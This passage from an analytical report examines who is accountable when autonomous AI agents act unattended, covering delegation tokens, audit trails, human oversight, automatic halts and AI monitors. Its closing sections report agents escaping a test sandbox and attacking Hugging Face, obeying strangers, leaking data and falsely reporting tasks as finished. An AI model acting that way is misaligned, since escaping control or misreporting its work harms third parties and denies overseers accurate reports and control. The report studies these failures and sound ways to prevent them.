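The supplier has little reason to turn away a large order, so the distributor would want its own gateway to enforce these limits by checking each request before it leaves the company.

There are two main ways to narrow a token. In token exchange, the agent asks the authorisation server for a more restricted token to pass on. This keeps control in one place and makes access easier to withdraw, but every handover has to wait for the server. Newer formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let a token's holder create a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. That suits fast-moving groups of agents, but in South's view, the problem of how to withdraw these copies is largely unsolved.

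Neither method guarantees sensible limits. Jones et al. say that a new token might be narrower but don't require it to be, and an ordinary permission such as "place orders" doesn't set a maximum quantity. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe permissions in this level of detail. Someone at the distributor would still have to decide that 300 pumps was the right number.

Strict narrowing can also conflict with ordinary financial controls. An agent can only pass on authority that it has, so the stock agent would need some authority to pay before it could delegate payment. Many companies deliberately separate buying from paying. In those companies, the payment agent's authority would come from the finance department, and a complete record would have two chains leading to two different people.

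### Where the person drops out of the record

In the distributor's case, the person may be missing from the start, because a change in the stock figures triggered the work and the agent used its own credentials. Even if the first token contained the manager's name, the name can disappear later.

Any token exchange can drop the person or the agent from the record. Jones et al. let the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token that identifies both. If the request includes the person's token but none for the agent, the result is impersonation, and the agent is missing from the record.

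Older systems are another weak point because many accept only a simple key. South suggests that a gateway translate a detailed agent token into whatever the old system expects. This is practical, but the old system then logs only the key, so the distributor would have to keep the gateway's log and be able to match its entries with the old system's.

Actions are also harder to trace across company boundaries. The supplier may be unable to tell what "operations-manager" means in the distributor's directory. McGuinness (2026) notes in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent agents acting for people across several token formats.

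Privacy measures can also make tracing harder. Bertocci advises organisations that want to prevent tracking to give the same person a different identifier at each service. If the distributor's privacy team did this, an investigator trying to match the supplier's records with the bank's would find two unrelated identifiers. South sees a deep tension between privacy and accountability, because the traceability that an auditor needs can also be used to build detailed profiles of people.

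### Chains of agents

These problems grow when agents start sub-agents, which may start others. South calls this recursive delegation. A bank at the end of such a chain needs to verify the whole path back to the person, not only the last agent's identity.

RFC 8693 offers limited help. Jones et al. describe the nested entries in a token as a history trail, but earlier actors are "informational only", and the receiving system must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The April 2026 IETF draft *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* notes that the RFC doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path over a series of token exchanges. A server could presumably omit an earlier agent from a new token, and the recipient might never know.

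*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a related draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), proposes six ways to maintain such a path, including one that discloses all of it and one that discloses only part. Its authors work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, so there is commercial interest in the problem. Both texts are works in progress.

Researchers have proposed other extensions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a layer added to OAuth that provides information about who the user is. It also suggests that users set a policy in one place and have it apply automatically to all their agents. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and a procedure for validating a delegation chain.

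*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, found that authentication was the most mature function. The standards partly covered simple delegation but did not cover delegation chains with several steps. A company that keeps its agents inside its own network, with one authorisation server, can trace most actions reasonably well. The pump order, by contrast, involved a software firm, a supplier and a bank.

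Withdrawing authority from a chain is difficult too. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the manager cancelled the stock agent's access at 02:11, a token already issued to the payment agent could remain valid until it expired. South suggests capping how many times an agent can use a credential, to limit the possible damage even if the cancellation arrives late.

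### NIST's work on agent identity

The US government is trying to bring some order to this. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Their document is a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), and much of it consists of questions for industry. They ask:

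- how to handle authority that an agent uses on someone's behalf
- how to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict
- how to make sure that agents log their actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter
- how to connect an agent's actions to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny their part

Security specialists call the last of these non-repudiation. NIST was still asking about it in 2026, which is fairly good evidence that no accepted answer existed.

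The proposed project would focus on agents inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. At the distributor, it would cover the stock agent's access to internal records but not the supplier's sales agent.

Comments closed on 2 April. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for November, reports over 600 formal responses. Some came from companies with products to sell, such as SpruceID, which develops identity wallets and digital credentials and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). Identity companies can be expected to see agents as an identity problem, though that doesn't make their comments wrong.

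NIST ran a separate consultation on agent security, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses. Several companies, including Okta and Twilio, wanted agents to have distinct identities. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

*Back to the Future* draws on the comments on the concept paper. NIST warns against five practices: sharing credentials, using keys that rarely or never expire, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. It presents most of these as old security problems that agents make worse. It proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to "the user or system operating the agent". This wording would allow an agent to be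 tied to a system rather than a person, as Singapore's framework also does.

If people approve requests out of habit, the log still contains a named person's approval for every action, which looks like excellent evidence even if nobody read the requests. NIST warns that habitual approval undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide.

According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, replaces the concept paper's "AI"), the centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The demonstration project is still being planned.

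### A proposal without a central authority

OAuth depends on an authorisation server that everyone involved trusts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for agents that operate where no such server exists. It uses decentralised identifiers, which are names derived from cryptographic keys. No central body has to issue the name, and whoever holds the matching private key can prove control of it.

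In one example, Alice owns a trading agent called AgentX. She signs a record of ownership and a separate permission for the agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Both go on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Before each trade goes through, the system checks that Alice owns the agent, that she granted the permission, and that it has not expired or been cancelled. Trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes so that a cancellation has time to take effect.

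For the pump order, the supplier could check the manager's signed permission without access to the distributor's directory. The manager also couldn't plausibly deny having signed it, unless someone had stolen the signing key.

The design is supported by proofs and a worked example, but it hasn't been tried in practice. Ramil and colleagues say the system can prove who is liable, but acknowledge that it can't make that person pay anything beyond money locked up in advance. Even the claim that it can prove liability seems too strong. A signature proves that somebody used a particular key. Connecting the key to Alice requires someone to have checked her identity, and the paper discusses owners who use pseudonyms. A court would have to decide whether Alice is liable.

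The proposal also includes a check for agents that have secretly changed. In the example, AgentX normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alert when this rises to 280. The check may catch someone who has swapped the underlying model. It would probably have found nothing wrong with the stock agent, because that agent was running normally on a false figure.

### When a trusted agent works for the wrong party

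A complete record of an agent's actions can still point to the wrong party. This can happen when someone with fewer rights gets a trusted program to misuse its authority. Computer security has long called such a program a "confused deputy".

South describes a chief financial officer who sets up an agent to answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent has the officer's permissions, so it can read salaries that most people in the channel can't. When one of them asks a question, the agent may reveal confidential pay. The access log would show an authorised agent reading data on the officer's behalf, and every token would be valid.

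The pump order is similar, though nobody intended any abuse. The software firm's job was to report stock levels, and it had no right to buy goods for the distributor. But the stock agent treated the firm's figure as a reason to buy, so the firm in effect triggered a £90,000 purchase. An attacker who gained control of the feed could do the same on purpose. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document or message that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to prevent it and limit the damage.

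Tokens don't handle this well because they record who passed authority to whom, and the feed passed no authority to the stock agent. It supplied data, and the link between that data and the purchase was inside the model. To find that link, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it acted. Booth and colleagues include this kind of tracking among their areas of interest.

For the chat channel, the obvious remedy is to let the agent use only permissions that everyone present shares. South says that no standard method exists for this, and that the more detailed access controls that could do it are complex to set up. A simpler remedy for the stock agent would be to have it compare a sudden fall in stock with recent sales before ordering anything.

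### Scattered logs and runs that don't repeat

Even without an attacker, someone has to piece together records held in different places. The software firm has a record of the figure it sent, the platform provider may have the model's inputs and outputs, and the authorisation server has a list of the tokens it issued. The supplier has its side of the negotiation, and the bank has a record of the payment. Some of these organisations may refuse to share their records without a contract or a court order. The Five Eyes agencies gave fragmented logs as one reason nobody could explain the mistaken payment in their example.

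The entries may not match either, because each exchange produces a new token with its own serial number. NIST mentions a draft standard called Transaction Tokens that would carry information about the original authorisation through a chain of calls. Until something like it is in general use, investigators will often have to match records by time, amount and invoice number.

A complete log can also be too long for a person to read. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction from an analyst into hundreds of separate actions within seconds.

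Engineers often investigate a fault in ordinary software by running it again with the same input. Rerunning an agent may not reproduce the fault, because the model can respond differently each time. Given the same figure of 12 pumps, the stock agent might order 400 on the second run and keep the right to return them. The provider may also have updated the model by then, and the supplier's agent may make a different offer. The distributor therefore needs to save the instructions, the data, the model version and the results of each tool call when the agent acts.

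Repeated runs still have some value. If the stock agent placed an enormous order in 30 out of 100 attempts, ordinary testing could probably have revealed the problem. If it did so once in 10,000, the manager would have a much better excuse for missing it.

The log may also contain an explanation that the model generated, such as "stock is critically low, demand is surging". This is a useful clue, but it is another output of the model and may not accurately describe how the model arrived at 1,500 pumps. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their intent. It is much easier to record what an agent wrote about its reasons than to show that the text is true.

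### What a perfect trail would prove

If all of these problems were solved, the distributor could show that the operations manager gave the stock agent authority to buy pumps on a certain date, with certain limits. It could show that this agent, running a known version of the model, read the figure of 12, accepted the supplier's terms and ordered 1,500 pumps, and that the payment agent paid for them. It could also show whether each step was within the permissions granted. This would largely explain the order and clear anyone whose credentials the agent had not used.

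It would not show that the manager intended to buy 1,500 pumps, or foresaw that an agent might. A person who grants authority permits many possible actions, most of which they never think about. An employer who gives a buyer a company credit card has authorised the buyer's purchases in much the same sense, but can at least ask the buyer why they made them.

Some newer systems are designed to record more of what a person wanted. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs an "Intent Mandate" containing a general instruction. A second signed record, the "Cart Mandate", covers the specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. If the manager had signed an Intent Mandate for up to 300 pumps with the right to return them, the 02:10 order would clearly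 have been outside it. If the mandate had said only to keep enough pumps in stock to meet demand, the order might have qualified, and the signature would be very little evidence of what the manager had in mind.

The limits may therefore be the most revealing part of the trail. If the manager set no maximum quantity, the record will show that, along with the date and perhaps the name of whoever approved it. To judge whether this was careless, the distributor would need evidence that no token contains: what the tests showed, whether anyone warned about the feed, and whether the manager was allowed to set a limit.

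## Can the owner notice and stop a harmful action in time?

A missing limit matters less if somebody is watching the agent and can step in. That is easy to arrange for one agent that acts a few times a day, but it soon becomes impossible for dozens of busy agents, mostly because they take more actions than people can watch.

### How much a person can check

Suppose, for illustration, that the distributor runs 40 agents and each takes 500 actions a day, such as sending a message, changing a record or placing an order. Reviewing all 20,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

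Checking a random sample is cheaper but misses most of the harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 20 harmful actions occur every day. Someone who checks 200 actions at random spends an hour and forty minutes on it. The chance of finding at least one harmful action is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

The reviewer would see nothing wrong on about four days out of five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action each day, the distributor would have to check about 2,800 actions, which is 23 hours of work, and would still find only about three of the 20 harmful ones. Random checks are useful for estimating how often agents fail over a month, but they are a poor way to stop a particular failure.

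Choosing which actions to check helps much more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a paper by the AI company Anthropic, estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public programming interface were irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions. At that rate, the 40 agents would take 160 irreversible actions a day, which one person could check in 80 minutes. The share would probably be higher for agents that make purchases and payments, since about half of the activity in Anthropic's data was software development.

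All of this holds only if 30 seconds is enough to recognise a harmful action. If stock appeared to be down to 12, a discounted order for 1,500 pumps might look like good work to anyone who didn't know how many were actually in the warehouse.

### What a delay costs

For an agent that repeats a mistake, a simple product gives the approximate harm:

harm = actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent × harm per action

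An agent that wrongly issues 20 refunds an hour, each for £50, costs its deployer £1,000 an hour. If it starts at 02:10 and the owner stops it at 07:10, the loss is £5,000. If a night technician stopped it after 15 minutes, the loss would be £250.

Stopping an agent takes time because a system has to detect the problem, a person has to see the alert and understand it, someone has to decide to intervene, and the halt has to take effect. Shortening one of these delays may achieve little if another is long. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment in September 2026. An alert fired within about 12 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

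The product can also understate the harm, because other people and systems act on the mistake in the meantime. In the pump example, the supplier promised the installation firm's pumps to the distributor before the operations manager woke up.

This reasoning fails for irreversible actions. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, the first action does all the harm, so only a control that acts before the deletion can help. The pump order was similar. The agent placed a single order, so there was no series of mistakes to interrupt, and it had already given up the right to reverse the purchase. An alarm at 02:11 might have woken the manager in time to stop the payment, but not the contract.

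An owner needs to catch a reversible action before the deadline for undoing it. If a supplier accepts cancellations until eight in the morning, an owner who checks at seven can still cancel the order, so nobody needs to watch overnight.

### How well people oversee automated systems

Even someone watching the screen may miss an error. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the system doesn't flag and to follow its incorrect advice.

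In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, while others watched the instruments without help. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report. Students without it missed about 3% of those events, although the instruments showed both groups the same information.

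Professionals are also susceptible. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but not nearly enough to make the reader an independent check. This raises doubts about the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

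An owner who gets frequent alerts may start to ignore them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one during the same patient visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also made acceptance less likely, but the researchers found no effect of workload itself. For an agent's owner, this suggests removing duplicate alerts before hiring more people to read them.

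These studies are limited as evidence about agents, because flying a simulator, reading scans and prescribing drugs are different from approving an agent's purchases, and the mammography study included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce. But rare errors are probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved 999 correct orders has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

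Most of the available data on working agents comes from programmers who are present. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure fits NIST's warning about habitual approval, but it doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. This seems plausible and fairly reassuring for programmers at their desks. An owner who is asleep cannot watch or intervene, so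 the same shift would leave a background agent with no oversight.

### Whether requiring human oversight makes sense

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or contentious system.

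Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution, rather than have agencies remove the human and let the algorithm run alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. By the same test, someone would have to show that the distributor's operations manager could catch a bad order, for instance by planting some in a trial.

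Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but sees this as a reason to design oversight better. Institutions have long supervised people they don't fully trust, and Laux wants similar checks on the people who oversee AI. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also slow a process down or give those affected someone to appeal to. A policy that fails to catch errors may still serve one of these other purposes, but lawmakers should be clear about which purposes they want it to serve.

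*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to information about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. At 02:10, the operations manager had suitable intentions but was asleep, with no information about the situation and no way to use any power over the agent.

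Green's criticism is strongest against oversight in which one person approves a stream of decisions, and the replies do little to defend that arrangement. They do show that human oversight can work if an organisation gives the overseer few cases and enough information and time to judge them. A deployer may be able to meet those conditions for 160 actions a day, but not for 20,000.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

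Financial firms had to deal with fast unattended software before AI agents existed. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The account here comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

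Knight's order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the Power Peg switch for another purpose. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

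From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without counting how many it had already filled, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

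Senior staff at Knight noticed at the market opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew steadily, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Someone had to watch the monitoring screen because it issued no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

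Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Technical staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. An owner who is woken to stop an agent could also make things worse by acting quickly without understanding the fault, so any plan that relies on waking the owner should have them disconnect the system before diagnosing the fault.

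Ordinary safeguards could have prevented the loss. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have identified the missed server. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading, but it had fixed only that fault.

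Knight was the only respondent. It paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a formal censure and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order did not penalise the technician who had missed the server or the chief executive, who had signed a defective certificate about the firm's controls in March. Knight's orders also affected other traders by helping to move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

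This was the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders above set limits. These controls are therefore meant to work without anyone watching. No similar rule covers the heating distributor's stock agent.

### Controls that act before the owner does

With a spending cap of £18,000 a night, a fault in the stock agent that goes unnoticed for three nights costs at most £54,000. The cap has to apply to total spending across all orders and agents. An agent with a limit of 300 pumps per order could buy 1,500 by placing five orders, and several agents that each stay within their own limits could together spend more than the company can afford. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but no automatic limit for the firm as a whole.

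An automatic halt stops the agent when something unusual happens, for example when it places more orders in an hour than in a normal week. The threshold is hard to choose. A cold spell can cause a real surge in demand for heating pumps, and the distributor will lose sales if the agent stops then. If the threshold is too high, the halt comes late, and if it's too low, staff will get used to restarting the agent without checking what happened. For purchases, a false alarm usually delays orders by only a few hours, so a fairly low threshold makes sense.

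A halt also needs to leave things in a safe state. If the system stops the payment agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay the invoice again. The agent or a person should check with the bank before the agent resumes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a combination of closed environments, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system itself fails, a sensible default for anything that can't safely run uncontrolled. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

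The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automated system has decided to order a halt. At its average rate, Knight would have made about 52,000 trades and lost $6 million in that time. A halt that fast is much better than one that takes two and a half hours, but it is useful only with quick detection and a clear rule about who may order it. The system also covers OpenAI's own research work, so a customer's named owner can't use it to stop an agent.

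Staged release limits the damage an untested agent can do. The stock agent might spend a month only recommending orders, then buy for one warehouse with a small budget, and get the full budget after that. Such a trial can miss rare faults. If one in 1,000 of an agent's orders is disastrous, there is an 82% chance that 200 trial orders will contain none. Staging also has to expose the agent to real conditions gradually. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that used it began on a single day, so the staged installation gave no protection.

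Making actions reversible gives the owner time. The distributor could:

- hold large orders until a person arrives at eight
- schedule payments for midday
- move deleted records to an archive for 30 days
- refuse any purchase that gives up the right of return

The delay should match the time a person takes to respond. The blockchain proposal by Ramil and colleagues made large trades wait about 13 minutes, which might suit a trader at a desk but would do little for an owner who is asleep. If the agent has to wait until morning, however, a discount may expire, or a payment may come too late for a business that needs to settle at once.

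Executives seem to want such controls. In a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance, *Agentic Explainability at Scale* found that 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical. The survey records opinions and doesn't show how many of the executives' companies have these safeguards. The paper's authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

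### Singapore's checkpoints for financial agents

Finance has the most developed proposal for controls of this kind. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology firms in July 2026. Its premise is that agents act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia puts it in its summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*.

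SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's proposed action and its execution. The checkpoint verifies that the action is within the agent's mandate and the firm's risk limits, and records it. The action can then proceed or go to a person for review. Fintech News Singapore lists payments, trading orders and credit approvals among the actions agents might take. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), firms have tested the framework in areas including payments and treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews.

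A checkpoint can only enforce limits that somebody has written, but at the distributor, one with a 300-pump limit would have held the 02:10 order and created a record before any money moved. That record would have been more useful than logs that investigators have to assemble later.

SAFR is an industry framework. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank doesn't break any rule by ignoring it. Banks still face pressure to limit what their agents can do. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports that Menon, a former head of MAS, asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison is good but may be too generous to agents. A portfolio manager can't place thousands of orders in a minute, so equal limits on each trade would allow an agent to do much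 more damage.

### AI systems that watch agents

Another AI system may be able to check everything an agent does when people are too slow to do so. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor built after a model for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The monitor reviews the whole run, so it can detect a problem that isn't obvious from any single step. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. If a background agent is paused when no one is available to decide, it should stay paused until someone is.

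OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged all the cases the safeguards missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but the company had already learned from these failures when it built the safeguards, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

Anthropic built an automatic checker to replace many of the approval requests in its coding agent. The checker missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. At that rate, a checker watching the 40 agents would miss about three of the 20 harmful actions each day. That is far better than a person checking actions at random, but not good enough for actions that nobody can undo.

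*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) reports on a research system at Barclays that flags agents when they seem about to do something risky.

A monitor is most useful when it has information that the agent lacks. If it reads the same faulty stock feed as the agent, it probably won't flag an order for 1,500 pumps. Giving the monitor recent sales figures would help more than giving it a better model.

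### Which agents an owner can supervise

An owner can supervise an agent while it runs if a person can notice, understand and stop a mistake before it causes irreversible harm. This depends on the agent's work and the deployer's staffing. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. That could be reasonable for 40 agents that handle large sums but excessive for one that orders pumps.

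| Agent | When a mistake becomes final | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reports that specialists read | When a specialist approves the draft | Supervise it through those specialists |
| Closes routine support tickets | After days, since staff can reopen them | Check alerts and a sample each morning |
| Orders stock that the company can cancel until eight | At eight | Review large orders at seven |
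| Orders stock with no right to cancel | At once | Set limits beforehand |
| Pays invoices or trades shares | Within seconds or minutes | Set limits beforehand and have an automatic halt |
| Permanently deletes records | At once | Require approval or remove the permission |

The same agent can move from one row to another when its terms change. The owner could supervise the stock agent until it accepted the supplier's offer and lost the right to return the pumps. An owner who relies on reviewing orders in the morning therefore has to stop the agent from giving up the terms that make the review useful, such as the right to return goods.

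If only limits set in advance can control an agent, its owner reviews its activity during the day. The operations manager would check how often the stock agent reached its cap, which orders the system had held and whether the alarms still reached someone, then adjust the limits. One person can do this for several agents, provided that the company lets the manager change the limits and doesn't leave them to a technical team that never sees the orders.

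## Who answered when agents caused harm unattended?

Limits and alarms sometimes fail, and then somebody has to explain the harm, repair it and perhaps pay for it. Four cases between December 2025 and July 2026 give some idea of who does. Researchers staged one, and the agents' owners dealt with the consequences themselves. In the other three, which involved agents run by OpenAI and Amazon, the company answered as an organisation, and its public explanations did not name an employee as the agent's owner.

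### A staged test with real owners

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that IMDA advises against leaving unsupervised for long. Each had an email account, a place in a group chat, a memory that lasted between conversations and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

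Each agent had an owner, defined in this study as the person who set it up, administered it and could withdraw its permissions. Most official guidance leaves these powers with technical teams.

In the best-known incident, a researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent she didn't own, and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its entire email setup. She approved this twice, and Ash did it. Ash's owner, who had spent a long time getting the email to work, wrote "You broke my toy" and reinstalled it by hand.

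The damage was smaller than it first appeared, because Ash had wiped only the setup on its own machine. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox at the email provider. An owner who relied on that report would have wrongly believed that the reset had achieved its purpose. Nobody had to pay anything. The closest thing to a sanction came from an unrelated agent, which put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

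In a case closer to a background agent, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days before an owner intervened. They used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, so the bill was small. One of the agents had also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. In an earlier incident, an owner saw two agents answering each other, panicked and shut one down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. These owners had full power to stop their agents but misjudged when to use it.

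The researchers also found that the agents obeyed most requests from people who didn't own them. One gave a non-owner 124 email records, and another disclosed a bank account number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. The agents did resist some attacks, such as a request to help forge an email. Owners who were present could also reverse some mistakes quickly. After a researcher's complaints led Ash to agree to leave the group chat, one message from its owner made it stay.

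Shapira and colleagues don't decide who is responsible for these harms. The model's provider shapes an agent's behaviour through training, and the owner shapes it through instructions and permissions. They say they don't know who is responsible when those influences conflict. For the leaked personal data, they suggest two candidates: the person who requested the emails, and whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. In the email reset, the requester seems to deserve a large share of the responsibility, since she approved the reset twice. But if a real stranger had made the request, they might be impossible to find, and the owner would still have to repair the damage.

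The study shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do. The participants set out to cause trouble, the software was at an early stage, and the permissions were much broader than a careful company would allow. The study is also weaker evidence about background agents than its round-the-clock set-up suggests, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Still, a company's agent that reads incoming email will also receive requests from strangers, and its owner may not be there to overrule it.

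### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment, communicated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel and about 700 joined the attack. No person had directed them to.

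According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists.

Hugging Face noticed the attack, contained it and told law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The commercial AI models that Hugging Face's staff first tried refused to analyse records of an attack, so the staff used an openly available model to work through more than 17,000 logged events. This gave them a timeline, but they couldn't tell from it whose agents were involved.

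OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. Its technical report and a companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unapproved channel and notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
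| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of an internal service, which OpenAI then rebuilds |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

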